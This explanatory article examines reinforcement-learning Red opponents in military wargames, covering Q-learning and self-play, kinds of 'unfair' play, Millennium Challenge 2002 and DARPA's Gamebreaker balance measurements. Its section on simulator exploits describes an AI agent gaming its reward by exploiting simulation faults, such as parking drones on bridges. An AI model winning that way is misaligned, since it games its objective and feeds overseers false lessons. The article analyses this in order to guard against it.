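# Reinforcement learning opponents in military wargames, and why they are built to play unfairly

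## Wargames, their opponents and four meanings of unfair play

A wargame is a game in which people make military decisions against an opponent, with rules or a referee to decide the results. Officers sit at a map or a screen, give orders to imaginary forces, see the results and give new orders. By convention, the players' own side is Blue and the adversary's side is Red. Prussian officers gave the wargame its modern form two centuries ago, and for most of the time since, people have played Red as well as Blue. Some researchers and defence agencies now train software to play Red by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays a very large number of games and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Some sponsors also want this software to play in ways that a Blue commander would call unfair, which can mean at least four different things.

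Wargamers have never agreed on a definition of a wargame, but the definitions in use centre on human decisions. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a wargame needs players who make decisions, some friction that makes deciding hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. An opposing force is the most familiar source of friction, but scarce supplies or missing information can also provide it. The defence website War on the Rocks describes a typical round in which players and an opposing team write orders, and a third team assesses the outcome. Wargamers call this assessment adjudication. It can rely on expert judgement or on calculation with tables or a computer.

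When a computer works out movement, detection and losses, the software model it uses is the simulation. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), a simulation may determine a wargame's outcomes without being the wargame itself. NATO's test is whether people make the decisions, so an event in which software commands both sides is computer analysis, however many battles it runs. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, is more permissive and would, for some purposes, still count an event as a wargame if a capable enough program made a player's decisions. The stricter usage is more useful for a trained Red, because such an agent may complete all its training in battles without people and meet its first human opponent only afterwards. Any win rates a sponsor receives from that training are simulation results.

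In a small example, a board of 100 squares has a river across the middle and two bridges, one north and one south. Blue, played by a captain, has six supply trucks and two armoured escorts, and must get four trucks across the river within twelve turns. Red has two tank platoons and two scout drones. The captain's choice of bridge is part of the wargame. The simulation then does the arithmetic of moving the vehicles, working out who can see whom and removing the losses after each exchange of fire.

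The captain might be playing in a training game or an analytic one. A training game gives the captain practice at choosing a route under pressure. An analytic game helps answer someone else's question, such as whether two escorts are enough or whether to buy a longer-range gun. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the first as learning through the players' decisions and the second as learning from them. The two purposes can overlap. Between 1942 and 1945, a Royal Navy unit in the Western Approaches command used games to work out how U-boats were attacking convoys at night, and correctly inferred that they were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside. The same unit ran courses for officers about to go on escort duty. In a training game, a bad Red gives the trainee a wrong habit, which an instructor may notice. In an analytic game, its mistakes can influence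 a purchase. Neither kind of game predicts anything by itself because, as the UK Ministry of Defence cautions, a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

### Human and scripted Reds

William McCarty Little, the officer who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s, thought its power lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Playing that enemy well takes expertise. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) describes commanding Red in nine wargames over five years, each time with a team drawn from military and civilian intelligence agencies. The job requires a working knowledge of the adversary's doctrine, the methods of fighting that a force officially teaches and expects its commanders to follow. It also requires tact, because Red has to explain its decisions to Blue afterwards.

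People with these skills are scarce. According to *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the American services had no standard education or qualifications for people who play Red. Dale Rielage, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Gaming Must Get Red Right*, complains that Red at most Naval War College games is a "pickup team" whose members have rarely worked together, and that a senior but less experienced member has sometimes pushed a game to a questionable result by rank and force of personality. Human Reds also err in opposite directions. Between the world wars, American officers playing Japan used the Japanese fleet as they themselves would have, and so missed the Japanese emphasis on night fighting and the effect of Japanese torpedoes. In the Global War Games of 1979 to 1983, students playing Red concentrated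 on Blue's known weaknesses and ignored Red's own limitations.

Wargames are also expensive. American defence organisations reported spending at least $279 million on them in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, a figure GAO treats as a minimum because no one is required to track the cost. Typical awards from the Pentagon's wargaming incentive fund range from $200,000 to $500,000. These sums pay for whole games, and GAO does not separate out Red's share, but they suggest why few sponsors replay a game fifty times to check whether Red succeeded by luck.

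A scripted opponent, a computer player that follows rules written in advance by people, can replay a game many times without a break. At the bridges, its script might send both platoons to a bridge if a drone sees Blue vehicles nearby, and withdraw a platoon that has lost half its tanks. Black describes the common forms: plain lists of if-then rules; behaviour trees, which work through a branching set of checks and actions in a fixed order; and finite state machines, which switch between a few modes such as patrol, attack and retreat. All of them are easy to inspect, and the same situation generally produces the same move.

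Scripts are expensive to write because experts have to foresee the situations Red will meet, put their tactical knowledge into rules, and revise the rules whenever weapons or tactics change. The script cannot handle situations they fail to foresee. After two games, our captain will have noticed that any vehicle near the north bridge draws both platoons. In the third game, the captain sends one escort north as bait while the trucks cross in the south, and this will work every time until somebody rewrites the script.

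### Reinforcement learning and the trained Red

In reinforcement learning, the designers specify a situation, a set of permitted moves and a score, and the program, called the agent, learns tactics by playing. The state is the situation at one moment, which in this example means the turn number and the position and damage of every unit. In a game with hidden information, the agent receives only part of the state. An action is what the agent does next, here one order for each of Red's four units. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that stands in for what the designers want. Suppose they give Red one point for every truck destroyed. The policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each state, usually written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*.

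Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return counts later rewards as well as the next one:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Say γ is 0.9. If Red opens fire at once, it destroys one truck and the rest turn back, for a return of 1. If it waits three turns until the column is on the bridge, it destroys four trucks, for a return of 0.9³ × 4, or about 2.9. The ambush is the better choice even though it earns nothing for three turns.

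The agent does not know this at the start, when its moves are more or less random. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing as well as possible from then on. After every move it corrects the estimate a little:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If the agent valued waiting at 1, and waiting earned nothing but led to a state worth 4, then with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 1 + 0.1 × (3.6 − 1) = 1.26. Over many games, the value of the ambush spreads back to the earlier moves that set it up. The agent must also keep trying moves that look inferior, or it would never discover that one of them is better.

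Early programs stored these estimates in a table, with one cell for each pair of state and action. Even our toy example is too large for such a table, because its twelve units, one to a square, can be arranged in more than a billion billion ways. Black and Darken (2024) explain the modern solution, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values or produces the policy directly, and can generalise to states that did not appear in training.

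A person can't play Blue for a million training games, so the agent usually plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play. Once Red has learned to ambush Blue at the northern bridge, the copy playing Blue learns to cross at the southern one, and Red must learn to watch both. The bait that beat the script stops working on Red if Blue's copy found it during training.

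Black and Darken make a good case for opponents of this kind. Most senior officers have had the same schooling and similar careers, so they may think alike. An agent has no such background, but its only experience of war is the simulation, and it learns the simulation's assumptions as thoroughly as any officer learns those of a staff college.

The work also comes in a different order. A game must exist as software before training can begin, and many wargames do not. In Kayser-Bril's *Where the army does not use AI*, Jan Landsiedel, a wargaming specialist in the German armed forces' planning office, explains that wargames are largely analogue and that each is made for its own question, which makes digitising them expensive. Training then takes computing time, which Black and Darken try to limit to a few days on a defence department supercomputer. Once an agent is trained, playing a game takes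 little computing time, and in one experiment Black scored each agent over 100,000 games.

A trained agent may still play poorly. Trained agents can overfit to the situations they practised on and behave irrationally in new ones, and they have struggled with large scenarios. Black's most ambitious design, a hierarchy of learned commanders and subordinates, did not improve performance in its first tests. A simpler hybrid, in which a learned commander gives orders to scripted units, did better than learning or scripting alone, so a sponsor need not choose one method for all of Red. A trained policy also cannot join the discussion afterwards and explain its decisions, which Sullivan counts among a Red commander's main duties.

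Some AI Reds are built differently. In a November 2025 game described in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an off-the-shelf AI system played Russia in an Arctic crisis against NATO defence attachés. The organisers wanted a credible Russia, so they steered the system with prompts and a weighted model of Russian priorities. An agent that learns from a score for destroyed trucks is not trained to be a credible adversary unless the score also rewards that.

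### What "unfair" can mean

Blue players have long accused Red of cheating. Sullivan recalls the best-known case, the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, in which a Red team under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper exposed flaws in Blue's new concept of war. The command responded by resetting the game and heavily constraining Red. When Red is a trained opponent, the kind of unfairness Blue is alleging needs to be identified before anyone acts on the accusation, because the sponsor paid for some of the behavior Blue objects to.

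The mildest complaint is that the sides are unequal. Suppose Red's tank guns reach four squares and those of Blue's escorts reach two. Red can stay three squares away and fire, and Blue cannot fire back. This would be a flaw in a commercial board game, which is designed to be fair to its players. It is not a flaw in a wargame, because a competent enemy uses every asymmetry the rules allow. If the gun ranges are accurate, the captain has learned something true about those escorts.

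Unfair play can also mean departing from doctrine, as when Red's manuals require one platoon in reserve and the agent sends both to the north bridge on the first turn. Whether that is welcome depends on the question the game is meant to answer. Rielage's U.S. Naval Institute article distinguishes unconstrained play, which shows the most that an adversary's weapons could do, from play faithful to the adversary's mindset, which shows what Blue will probably meet. Planners call these the most dangerous and the most likely courses of action. An agent rewarded only for trucks has never seen a manual, so its play is unconstrained, which is why some sponsors want it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought such surprises in its Gamebreaker and COMBAT programmes. However, armies keep reserves for unforeseen events, and if the simulation contains no such events, the agent will find reserves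 useless.

Sponsors have much less reason to want an opponent with knowledge or reflexes that no real commander has. If the programmers give Red the full game state, it can act on the position of trucks behind a wood that neither drone has flown over. If the game runs in real time, Red can issue new orders ten times a second while the captain is still reading the first report. If Blue loses to such an opponent, it learns only that an all-seeing enemy would win. The Royal Navy's wartime gamers dealt with the same problem in human players by making the escort commanders look at the plot through a restrictive screen, with the U-boat tracks hidden. Similarly, a trained Red should receive reports only from its own sensors, and its orders should be delayed. These restrictions should match the real force rather than human limits in general, since some real weapons react faster than people.

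The last kind of unfair play, the simulator exploit, is the main hazard. It is a way of winning that depends on a fault or simplification in the simulation. Our software allows only one unit per square. Suppose it also gives Blue no weapon that can hit a drone. Red parks a drone over each bridge. The trucks, which in reality would drive underneath, stop on the near bank, and the tanks destroy all six. Red gets a perfect score, but the captain has learned nothing about any real enemy. A procurement office reading the result might buy anti-drone guns to solve a problem that exists only in the simulation.

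People find such tricks too, but a human Red usually knows they are silly, and an umpire can overrule them. In training, the only check is normally the simulation's own rules. The learning method cannot distinguish exploiting a fault from using a sound tactic, because both earn reward, and longer training gives it more chances to find faults.

An observer can't always tell from the play whether Red is using a legitimate asymmetry or exploiting an error in the simulator. If Red regularly fires from three squares away, that is legitimate when its real guns outrange Blue's. The same moves, with the same score, are a simulator exploit if somebody entered the guns' range as 4 when the data had 2.

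## Deciding whether a wargame needs an opponent that breaks convention

A Red that departs from doctrine can upset the players and disrupt the schedule, so a sponsor needs a reason to ask for one. The usual reason is that Blue adapts to the enemy it rehearses against. If Red attacks the same way in every game, Blue becomes very good at stopping that attack, but a real adversary looks for one Blue has neglected. Van Riper, who commanded Red in Millennium Challenge 2002, described taking this approach to the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review: "We looked for their weakness and put our strength against it."

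### What a predictable Red does to Blue

Suppose the captain from the bridges now has to hold a ridge. A forward defence puts every platoon along the front slope. A mobile reserve thins out the front and keeps some platoons behind the ridge, ready to drive wherever Red turns up. Red can attack the front or go round the flank. Each commander chooses without seeing the other's choice, and these are Red's chances of winning:

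| | Blue defends forward | Blue keeps a mobile reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Red attacks frontally | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Red attacks the flank | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Neither attack is always the better one. If Red attacks frontally with probability *p*, its chance of winning is

against a forward defence: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

against a mobile reserve: 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Blue will choose whichever defence gives Red the lower chance of winning, so Red does best when the two chances are equal. At p = 0.5 they are, and Red wins half its games whatever Blue does. The same reasoning works for Blue. If Blue defends forward with probability *q*, a frontal attack wins 0.6 − 0.3*q* of the time and a flank attack 0.4 + 0.3*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/3, and Red again wins half the time. When Red chooses each attack half the time and Blue defends forward a third of the time, neither can do better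 by changing only its own plan. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and Red's chance of winning there, 0.5, is the value of the game.

Now suppose the captain trains only against frontal attacks, because Red's manual prescribes them. Red's frontal attack wins with probability 0.3 against a forward defence and 0.6 against a reserve, so the captain soon defends forward every time and wins seven games in ten. The training record shows no problem with this, but Red's best response is the flank attack, which wins with probability 0.7. Equilibrium play would have held Red to 0.5, so the captain's exploitability, the extra loss to a best response, is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

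Occasional surprises do not break this habit. If Red goes round the flank in one game out of five, it wins 0.38 of its games against a forward defence and 0.56 against a reserve, so the captain is still right to defend forward every time. That changes only when Red uses the flank in at least half its games. A Red that always makes the unconventional flank attack creates a similar problem, because the captain learns to keep a reserve every time. A plain frontal attack then wins 0.6 of games, an exploitability of 0.1. Blue needs a Red that can exploit whatever habit Blue has acquired, sometimes by using a textbook attack.

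A game this small doesn't need reinforcement learning, because a script that tosses a coin before each attack plays Red's equilibrium perfectly. Real wargames have far more plans than anyone can put in a table, and the one that matters may be one the designers never thought of. Black and Darken borrow a point from the economist Thomas Schelling, that no amount of analysis lets people list the ideas they would never have. They hope that agents with goals of their own can overcome this limit. That hope is reasonable up to a point, since an agent can combine the simulation's moves in ways its designers did not foresee, but it cannot add a move that the simulation lacks.

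Some human Red teams do the same job, but others fail at it. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a study by a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, lists the ways they fail. Some teams lose their independence by trying to work out what the sponsor wants. Others are too weak, perhaps for lack of money, to give Blue an interesting problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026) argues more broadly, without examining particular games, that the Pentagon now allocates wargaming resources in a way that reinforces comfortable assumptions about future wars. A trained Red won't change its play to please the sponsor, although the people who choose its reward may do so with the sponsor's wishes in mind.

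### Millennium Challenge 2002

The former U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge from 24 July to 15 August 2002 at a cost of about $250 million. More than 13,500 people took part. Some moved real ships, aircraft and troops, and others worked in a simulation that joined 42 models. The scenario was set in 2007, and Blue was testing a concept called rapid decisive operations. Myers (2002), writing from inside the command in *Millennium Challenge 2002*, explained that a permanent headquarters would study the enemy as a whole system, political and economic as well as military, and then use every instrument of national power against the enemy's will and ability to act, instead of wearing down his forces.

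*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), a history based on interviews with most of the senior officials, reports that Blue had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell and Red had 90 under Van Riper. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose Van Riper partly because he thought him devious, and announced beforehand that Red would have free play and could win. Van Riper had reason to doubt this, because in the command's previous big game the control group that refereed play told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never learned where they were.

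Van Riper (2002) wrote *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* before the event was over, but the Pentagon declassified part of the report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. He explains there that he expected Blue to intercept anything electronic, so couriers carried Red's most sensitive messages, and flashing lights replaced radio when aircraft taxied for take-off. His subordinates had long known one another and worked from broad orders, so they needed few instructions. Although Red fought unconventionally, Van Riper accepted strict limits on what he knew about Blue. His computer had no link to Blue's data, and filters kept Blue's true positions off the screens on which he followed his own units.

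Blue then gave Red an ultimatum with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. Washington had recently adopted a policy of pre-emption, and Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, so Van Riper concluded that war was coming and that he should start it. On 26 July Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use, keeping them over land. Blue did not react. When a second group of amphibious ships came through the straits early the next morning, Van Riper saw no option but to attack. Red fired missiles from the shore, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives ran at the fleet. By Zenko's account, the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defensive radar and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, in five or ten minutes.

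The control group ruled that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with thirty years in surface warfare examined the same attack for Red's report and judged the losses far heavier. According to Van Riper, the control group had set the losses by working backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

Kernan needed Blue to continue because paratroopers and marines were waiting to make real landings, and the transport aircraft were available for 36 hours. He had the control group refloat the fleet, and Red then faced more and more restrictions. The rules already barred Red from starting any significant attack between nine at night and nine in the morning, because the control group lacked staff for a night shift. The control group rewrote the rules twice in two days, and for a time Blue could start ground combat at night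 while Red could not. Red asked to have terrorists shoot down a transport aircraft, but the control group refused because the computer handling Blue's deployment schedule had too little spare memory to change the run. The control group also told Red to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and not to fire on the arriving transports.

From 29 July the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper stepped down as commander. When Blue later did not have enough force to take four islands, the control group had the defenders of two of them surrender. The control group also scripted the Red commander's location each day when Blue could not find him, until Blue killed him on schedule on 9 August.

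The dispute over chemical weapons shows how easily organisers can confuse an unrealistic Red with an inconvenient one. Van Riper wanted to use nerve gas if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not fit the character written for the Red commander. Van Riper replied that the character, as the game's own specialists had developed it, clearly would use gas. Kernan gave a more practical reason at a press briefing that September: the troops could not wait for contamination to clear, because they would lose their aircraft (U.S. Department of Defense, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The character also could not be checked against one real country. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) reported that the setting was Iran while the regime behaved more like Iraq's. A sponsor can avoid some of these disputes by writing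 down what Red may do, and why, before the first move.

Joint Forces Command eventually conceded in its 752-page final report, quoted by Zenko, that it had constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. The Defense Science Board had already called the event "more demonstration than experiment". Gary Anderson, who served on the Red team, now teaches the event as an example of how not to run a wargame (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015, *Six Rules for Wargaming*).

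The organisers also had a serious reply that bears directly on trained opponents. On their account, Red beat a fleet that was in the wrong place with some of its defences disabled. The real ships had to stay in fixed training lanes, clear of commercial traffic. The simulation copied their positions, which put the virtual fleet just off Red's coast, although the Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The ships' self-defence software came from a model of war on the open sea. It began attacking simulated airliners and merchant ships, so the organisers turned it off. Kernan acknowledged that the missing defences might explain why the cruise missiles did so well.

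Van Riper's report resolves only part of this. The naval expert learned of a separate fault that prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. He removed every hit by an air-launched missile and recounted the losses, but this restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, so the fault made little difference. The recount did not correct for the fleet's position or the missing self-defence, and nobody seems to have replayed the attack with both corrected. The figure of 19 ships is therefore a poor guide to the losses in a real Gulf war.

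Blue's lack of warning is better evidence, because it came before Red fired any missiles. Blue had noted in its 15 July intelligence summary that Red was training to hit a major ship with missiles from several directions at once. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment and could see both sides, said at the U.S. Department of Defense briefing that Blue's staff still had no idea the strike was coming, although its commander sensed it. The new intelligence method was supposed to prevent such surprises. Zenko adds that the command, in its final report, attributed the surprise largely to Blue's reliance on familiar, well-practised tactics. The captain on the ridge made the same mistake, and the fleet's position does not excuse Blue for making it.

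Faults in the simulation also helped Blue. Blue's ships fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. Most of Red's terrorist attacks had no measurable effect because the control group did not work out their results. Van Riper warned readers not to draw any conclusions from Blue's apparent success in missile defence. A purchasing office that ignored him would have suffered what Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready* calls "negative learning", in which players take false lessons from a flawed game.

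An agent trained in the same simulation would probably have done better than Van Riper in one way, because it would have met a fleet close to shore with its defences off in game after game and learned to rely on that. It would probably have done worse in another, because it would have had no couriers. Van Riper complained that the staff who scored Blue's attacks on Red's communications used a model and assumed that Red would switch to mobile phones and satellites, until someone briefed them on how he actually worked. An agent can only choose from its list of actions, so it could not invent a way round the rules and argue for it with a referee, as a person can.

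On the other hand, a software Red can win on the first morning without leaving thousands of troops idle. Kernan said he would rather test such concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and try again. If the command had run the opening fifty times on computers before the live exercise, it might have found both the misplaced fleet and the surprise attack. The surprise did teach people something, though. Bell, who lost the fleet, thought Van Riper had done exactly what a Red commander should, and by his own estimate went on to set up at least twenty red teams.

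### How live training forces handle the choice

Armies faced this choice in exercises with real troops long before anyone trained software to play Red. The U.S. Army's *Aggressor* (1961), a manual for an invented "maneuver enemy", puts realism first among that enemy's purposes. A later manual, FM 100-61, sets out the alternatives. When troops are preparing for a particular war, the opposing force should portray the named enemy as faithfully as the best available intelligence allows. More typically, the Army wants a composite of several foreign armies, a "challenging, uncooperative sparring partner" that represents real threats without predicting any of them.

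The composite is uncooperative, but it has a doctrine, which FM 100-61 sets out for an imaginary country called the State. Blue's officers may study this doctrine before the battle, and the opposing commander chooses freely within it. This is a sensible compromise for training because Blue cannot memorise the enemy's plan, but both sides can discuss a Blue defeat in shared terms. The designer of a trained Red agent could do the same by limiting it to actions that fit a written doctrine and letting it learn when to use each one.

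The Army still holds to the principle. Its student handbook (U.S. Army, 2020) defines the opposing force as non-cooperative, free-thinking and based on capabilities, a definition taken from the regulation *Operational Environment and Opposing Force Program* (U.S. Army, 2015). The regulation covers gaming and computer simulation as well as field training, so it would presumably apply to a software Red in an Army training game.

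In practice, an opposing force has less freedom than the wording suggests. Cash had commanded the National Training Center, the Army's desert training ground in California, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force. He explained that a soldier in that force can act freely, but that its commander is part of the conditions the centre sets to train the visitors. Everyone in the force may think freely, but that is less than being free to act. If a visiting brigade needs practice against a night attack, the opposing commander has to launch one.

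Aggressor squadrons, whose pilots play the enemy in air-combat training, lean further towards imitation. The Defense Science Board groups the Air Force's opposing force at Nellis and the Navy's at Fallon and Key West with the National Training Center, as teams that try to emulate an adversary's presumed tactics and equipment. A fighter pilot who has practised against the wrong turning radius or missile range may die as a result, so accuracy in those details matters more than novelty.

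Some Red teams look for any attack that could work instead of imitating a particular enemy. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to look for ways of finding and attacking its own missile submarines. Its analysts consider what physics and practical seamanship allow, and disregard the enemy's culture. The Missile Defense Agency's predecessor took the idea further in the 1990s. It asked about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers to defeat American missile defences using ordinary commercial parts and no classified information. The organisers deliberately chose people with no special expertise in missile defence. Successive teams completed more than a dozen such projects, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. These teams come closer than any aggressor squadron to what sponsors hope for from a trained Red. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether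 their work had much effect on the missile defence programme, so a sponsor should also decide in advance who will act on an unwelcome result.

### When an unconventional Red is the wrong choice

Beginners should usually meet a Red that follows the manual. The ridge example assumes that the captain can carry out either defence competently. Suppose instead that a class of new lieutenants places its platoons so badly that Red wins eight games in ten whatever either side chooses. The instructor then can't tell from the results which defence to use, and an inventive Red only adds to the confusion. The lieutenants need to face the same frontal attack repeatedly until they can stop it. Kernan made a related distinction when he described an exercise as a test against known doctrine, with fixed tasks and standards. It is hard to apply a standard when Red behaves differently every time. The easy Red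 may stay in use after the class has outgrown it, so the instructor should set a date or a score at which to stop using it.

A plan for war with a known enemy may also call for a faithful Red. Suppose intelligence officers believe, with probability *c*, that the enemy will attack the ridge frontally, as its doctrine prescribes. Otherwise, it will have studied the captain's habits and will go round the flank. If the captain always defends forward, Red's chance of winning is

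0.3c + 0.7(1 − c) = 0.7 − 0.4c

The equilibrium mixture holds Red's chance to 0.5 in either case. Defending forward is therefore better whenever *c* is above one half, and at *c* = 0.9 it cuts Red's chance to 0.34. A Blue that has trained only against an all-purpose trickster misses this gain because it refuses to use good intelligence. Other payoffs would change the threshold of one half.

The weak point in the argument is *c*. A doctrine manual may be out of date or written partly for foreign readers, and an enemy that learns of Blue's plan has good reason to depart from doctrine. Planners also tend to be most confident about the enemy they have rehearsed against most often. A cautious sponsor can test the plan against the faithful Red first, then against an uncooperative one, and report the two results separately. If the plan succeeds only against the faithful Red, the commander knows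 how much it depends on the intelligence being right.

A trained Red is hardest to justify in games about political judgement. In the ridge table, whatever Red gains, Blue loses. In a crisis, both governments usually want to avoid some of the same outcomes, including a war that neither intended. A Red rewarded only for winning gets no reward for accepting a face-saving compromise or considering public opinion at home. Ministers who practise against it may learn to treat every offer as a trick, which could be disastrous against an adversary looking for a way out. A designer could add political penalties to the reward, but would have to decide in advance how much a president would mind being humiliated, which is often what the game is meant to explore.

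Millennium Challenge had this defect even with people playing Red. Van Riper's side proposed talks and ceasefires, and Blue rejected them all. Van Riper accepted that the organisers could not have let negotiations succeed, since they had an invasion to rehearse, but he thought Blue's refusal even to begin talking made the event purely military. It is therefore not sound evidence about diplomacy. For studying diplomacy, a human Red who can explain a refusal or change its mind is more useful than a reinforcement learning agent that plays a thousand games overnight.

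### A test for choosing

A sponsor can settle most cases by asking these questions in order.

1. Can the players already beat a Red that follows the manual? If they cannot, give them that Red, and a script will do.
2. Does the outcome turn on bargaining or on reading the other side's intentions? If so, hire people to play Red.
3. Is the question what one named enemy will probably do? Start with a faithful Red, and check it by the methods for comparing an opponent with a real adversary. Add an uncooperative one if the intelligence could plausibly be wrong.
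4. Are the moves that worry the sponsor in the simulation? An agent will not discover couriers in software that has only radios, so either add them or use a human team.
5. Can the event survive a Red victory on the first morning? If a fixed timetable needs Blue alive on the second day, run the uncooperative Red beforehand, in software, and tell the players at the live event that Red is working to a script.

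## What DARPA asked for in Gamebreaker, COMBAT and DISCORD

A sponsor who wants an unconventional Red has to describe it well enough for a contractor to build it and someone else to check it. DARPA has tried to do this several times since 2020. In its Gamebreaker programme it set out to measure what makes a game unfair, and in COMBAT it asked directly for an AI Red. SCEPTER and DISCORD are meant to produce plans for American commanders instead of producing an opponent, but those plans also come from a simulation, so they may be just as useless outside it.

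### Gamebreaker's definition of balance

DARPA posted the *Gamebreaker* solicitation on 3 February 2020. It defines game balance as an inherent property of a game, reflected in how often players of equal skill win and lose. A game is unbalanced if its design makes one of two equally skilled players win far more than half the time.

Game companies want balance because lopsided games are dull and sell badly. They get it mostly by trial and error, releasing a game and then using win rates and players' complaints to decide what to weaken or strengthen. In its summary of the programme, DARPA gave the military "the opposite goal", since strategists look for technologies that create imbalance. Both first need to measure how much advantage a weapon gives. If a rifle wins 60% of fights, a game company weakens it, whereas a defence ministry that trusts the simulation buys it or, if the enemy already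 has it, looks for something to cancel the advantage.

DARPA wanted simulations of Mosaic warfare, its idea of assembling a force during a campaign from whatever sensors and weapons are available. Those simulations did not exist yet, so DARPA turned to video games. It assumed that once the simulations matured, a program like AlphaGo, which had mastered Go, or AlphaStar, which had mastered the science-fiction strategy game StarCraft II, would learn to win in them. But such programs learn to win under fixed rules, and DARPA wanted to know what happens when somebody changes the rules or adds a weapon.

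Each team had nine months to measure balance in one game and find what contributed most to it. It then had another nine months to change the game, predict the effects and repeat the work in a second game. DARPA capped each phase at $500,000, or $1 million for the whole award. It wanted teams to produce an "effective game balance state equation" that would predict a game's balance from its settings, and then to find the smallest change that would upset that balance.

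In the second phase, the government would also supply its own changes, to avoid what DARPA called "trivial or absurd solutions". A team choosing its own changes could double the health of every Red unit and claim to have broken the game. Predicting the effect of someone else's change is a fairer test of the method, but it does not test the simulation. For example, if the government gave Red a third scout drone in the bridge game, a team might correctly predict that Red would win more often. That prediction would still be useless to an army if Red won by parking drones on bridges.

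DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams, each with two games. Five teams chose StarCraft II. The other games included a football game and TORCS, a motor-racing game. DARPA wanted this variety because a method that works in two different games is more likely to work in a third, such as a Pentagon wargame. It also preferred games with several operating domains, imperfect information and units that differ in speed, range and cost. These features make a game resemble a military campaign in form, but DARPA did not ask the teams to show that the ranges or losses in their games matched those of any real force.

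### How to measure balance

Suppose two equally skilled agents, Red and Blue, play 1,000 games and win 500 each. The designers then raise the range of one of Red's missiles by 20% and run another 1,000 games. Red wins 640 of them, so the longer range has raised its win rate from 50% to 64%.

Some of that could be luck. For a win rate *p* measured over *n* independent games, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is

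√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. At 64% it is slightly smaller, 1.5 points. The error in the difference combines the two:

√(1.6² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.2 points

The change is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. The true effect is probably between 10 and 18 points. With only 100 games at each setting, the error would be about 7 points and the same result would be much less convincing. Smaller effects take more games to detect. The designers would need about 5,000 games at each setting to measure a change of 2 points with an error of 1 point.

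The calculation assumes that the two agents are equally skilled, so the designers have to check that they are. The simplest way is to have the agents swap sides. If agent A wins 350 of 500 games as Red and agent B wins 290 of 500, Red's overall rate is still 64%, but A is evidently the stronger player. If A had played only Red, the designers would have attributed its extra skill to the missile.

A harder problem is that Blue learned to play against the shorter missile. Suppose the designers retrain both agents and Red's win rate falls to 55%. Then 9 of the 14 points came from surprise, and only 5 remain once Blue has adapted. A planner might care about either the 14-point gain, which is closer to what happens in the opening battle, or the 5-point gain, which is closer to what happens later in the war. DARPA hoped for a model of balance that would reduce the burden of retraining, which is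 sensible on a budget of $1 million. But a model fitted only to agents that never adapt cannot distinguish the lasting gain from the initial one.

DARPA suggested a tornado plot as one way of showing which settings matter most. The designers lower and raise one setting at a time, keep the rest fixed, and draw a bar from the lower win rate to the higher one. With the longest bar at the top, the chart narrows downwards like a tornado. Invented figures for the missile game might look like this:

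| Setting | Red wins with setting cut by 20% | Red wins with setting raised by 20% | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile range | 36% | 64% | 28 points |
| Radar range | 44% | 56% | 12 points |
| Ship speed | 48% | 52% | 4 points |
| Reloading time | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

At 1,000 games per setting, each bar has an error of about 2.2 points, so the order of the last two is uncertain. The first two are enough for a crude state equation. If *m* and *r* are the percentage increases in missile and radar range, then

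Red's win rate ≈ 50 + 0.7m + 0.3r

If the sponsor calls the game broken when Red wins 60% of the time, raising missile range alone by about 14% is enough to break it. Radar range alone would have to rise by 33%, but that figure is a guess because it is well beyond what anyone tested.

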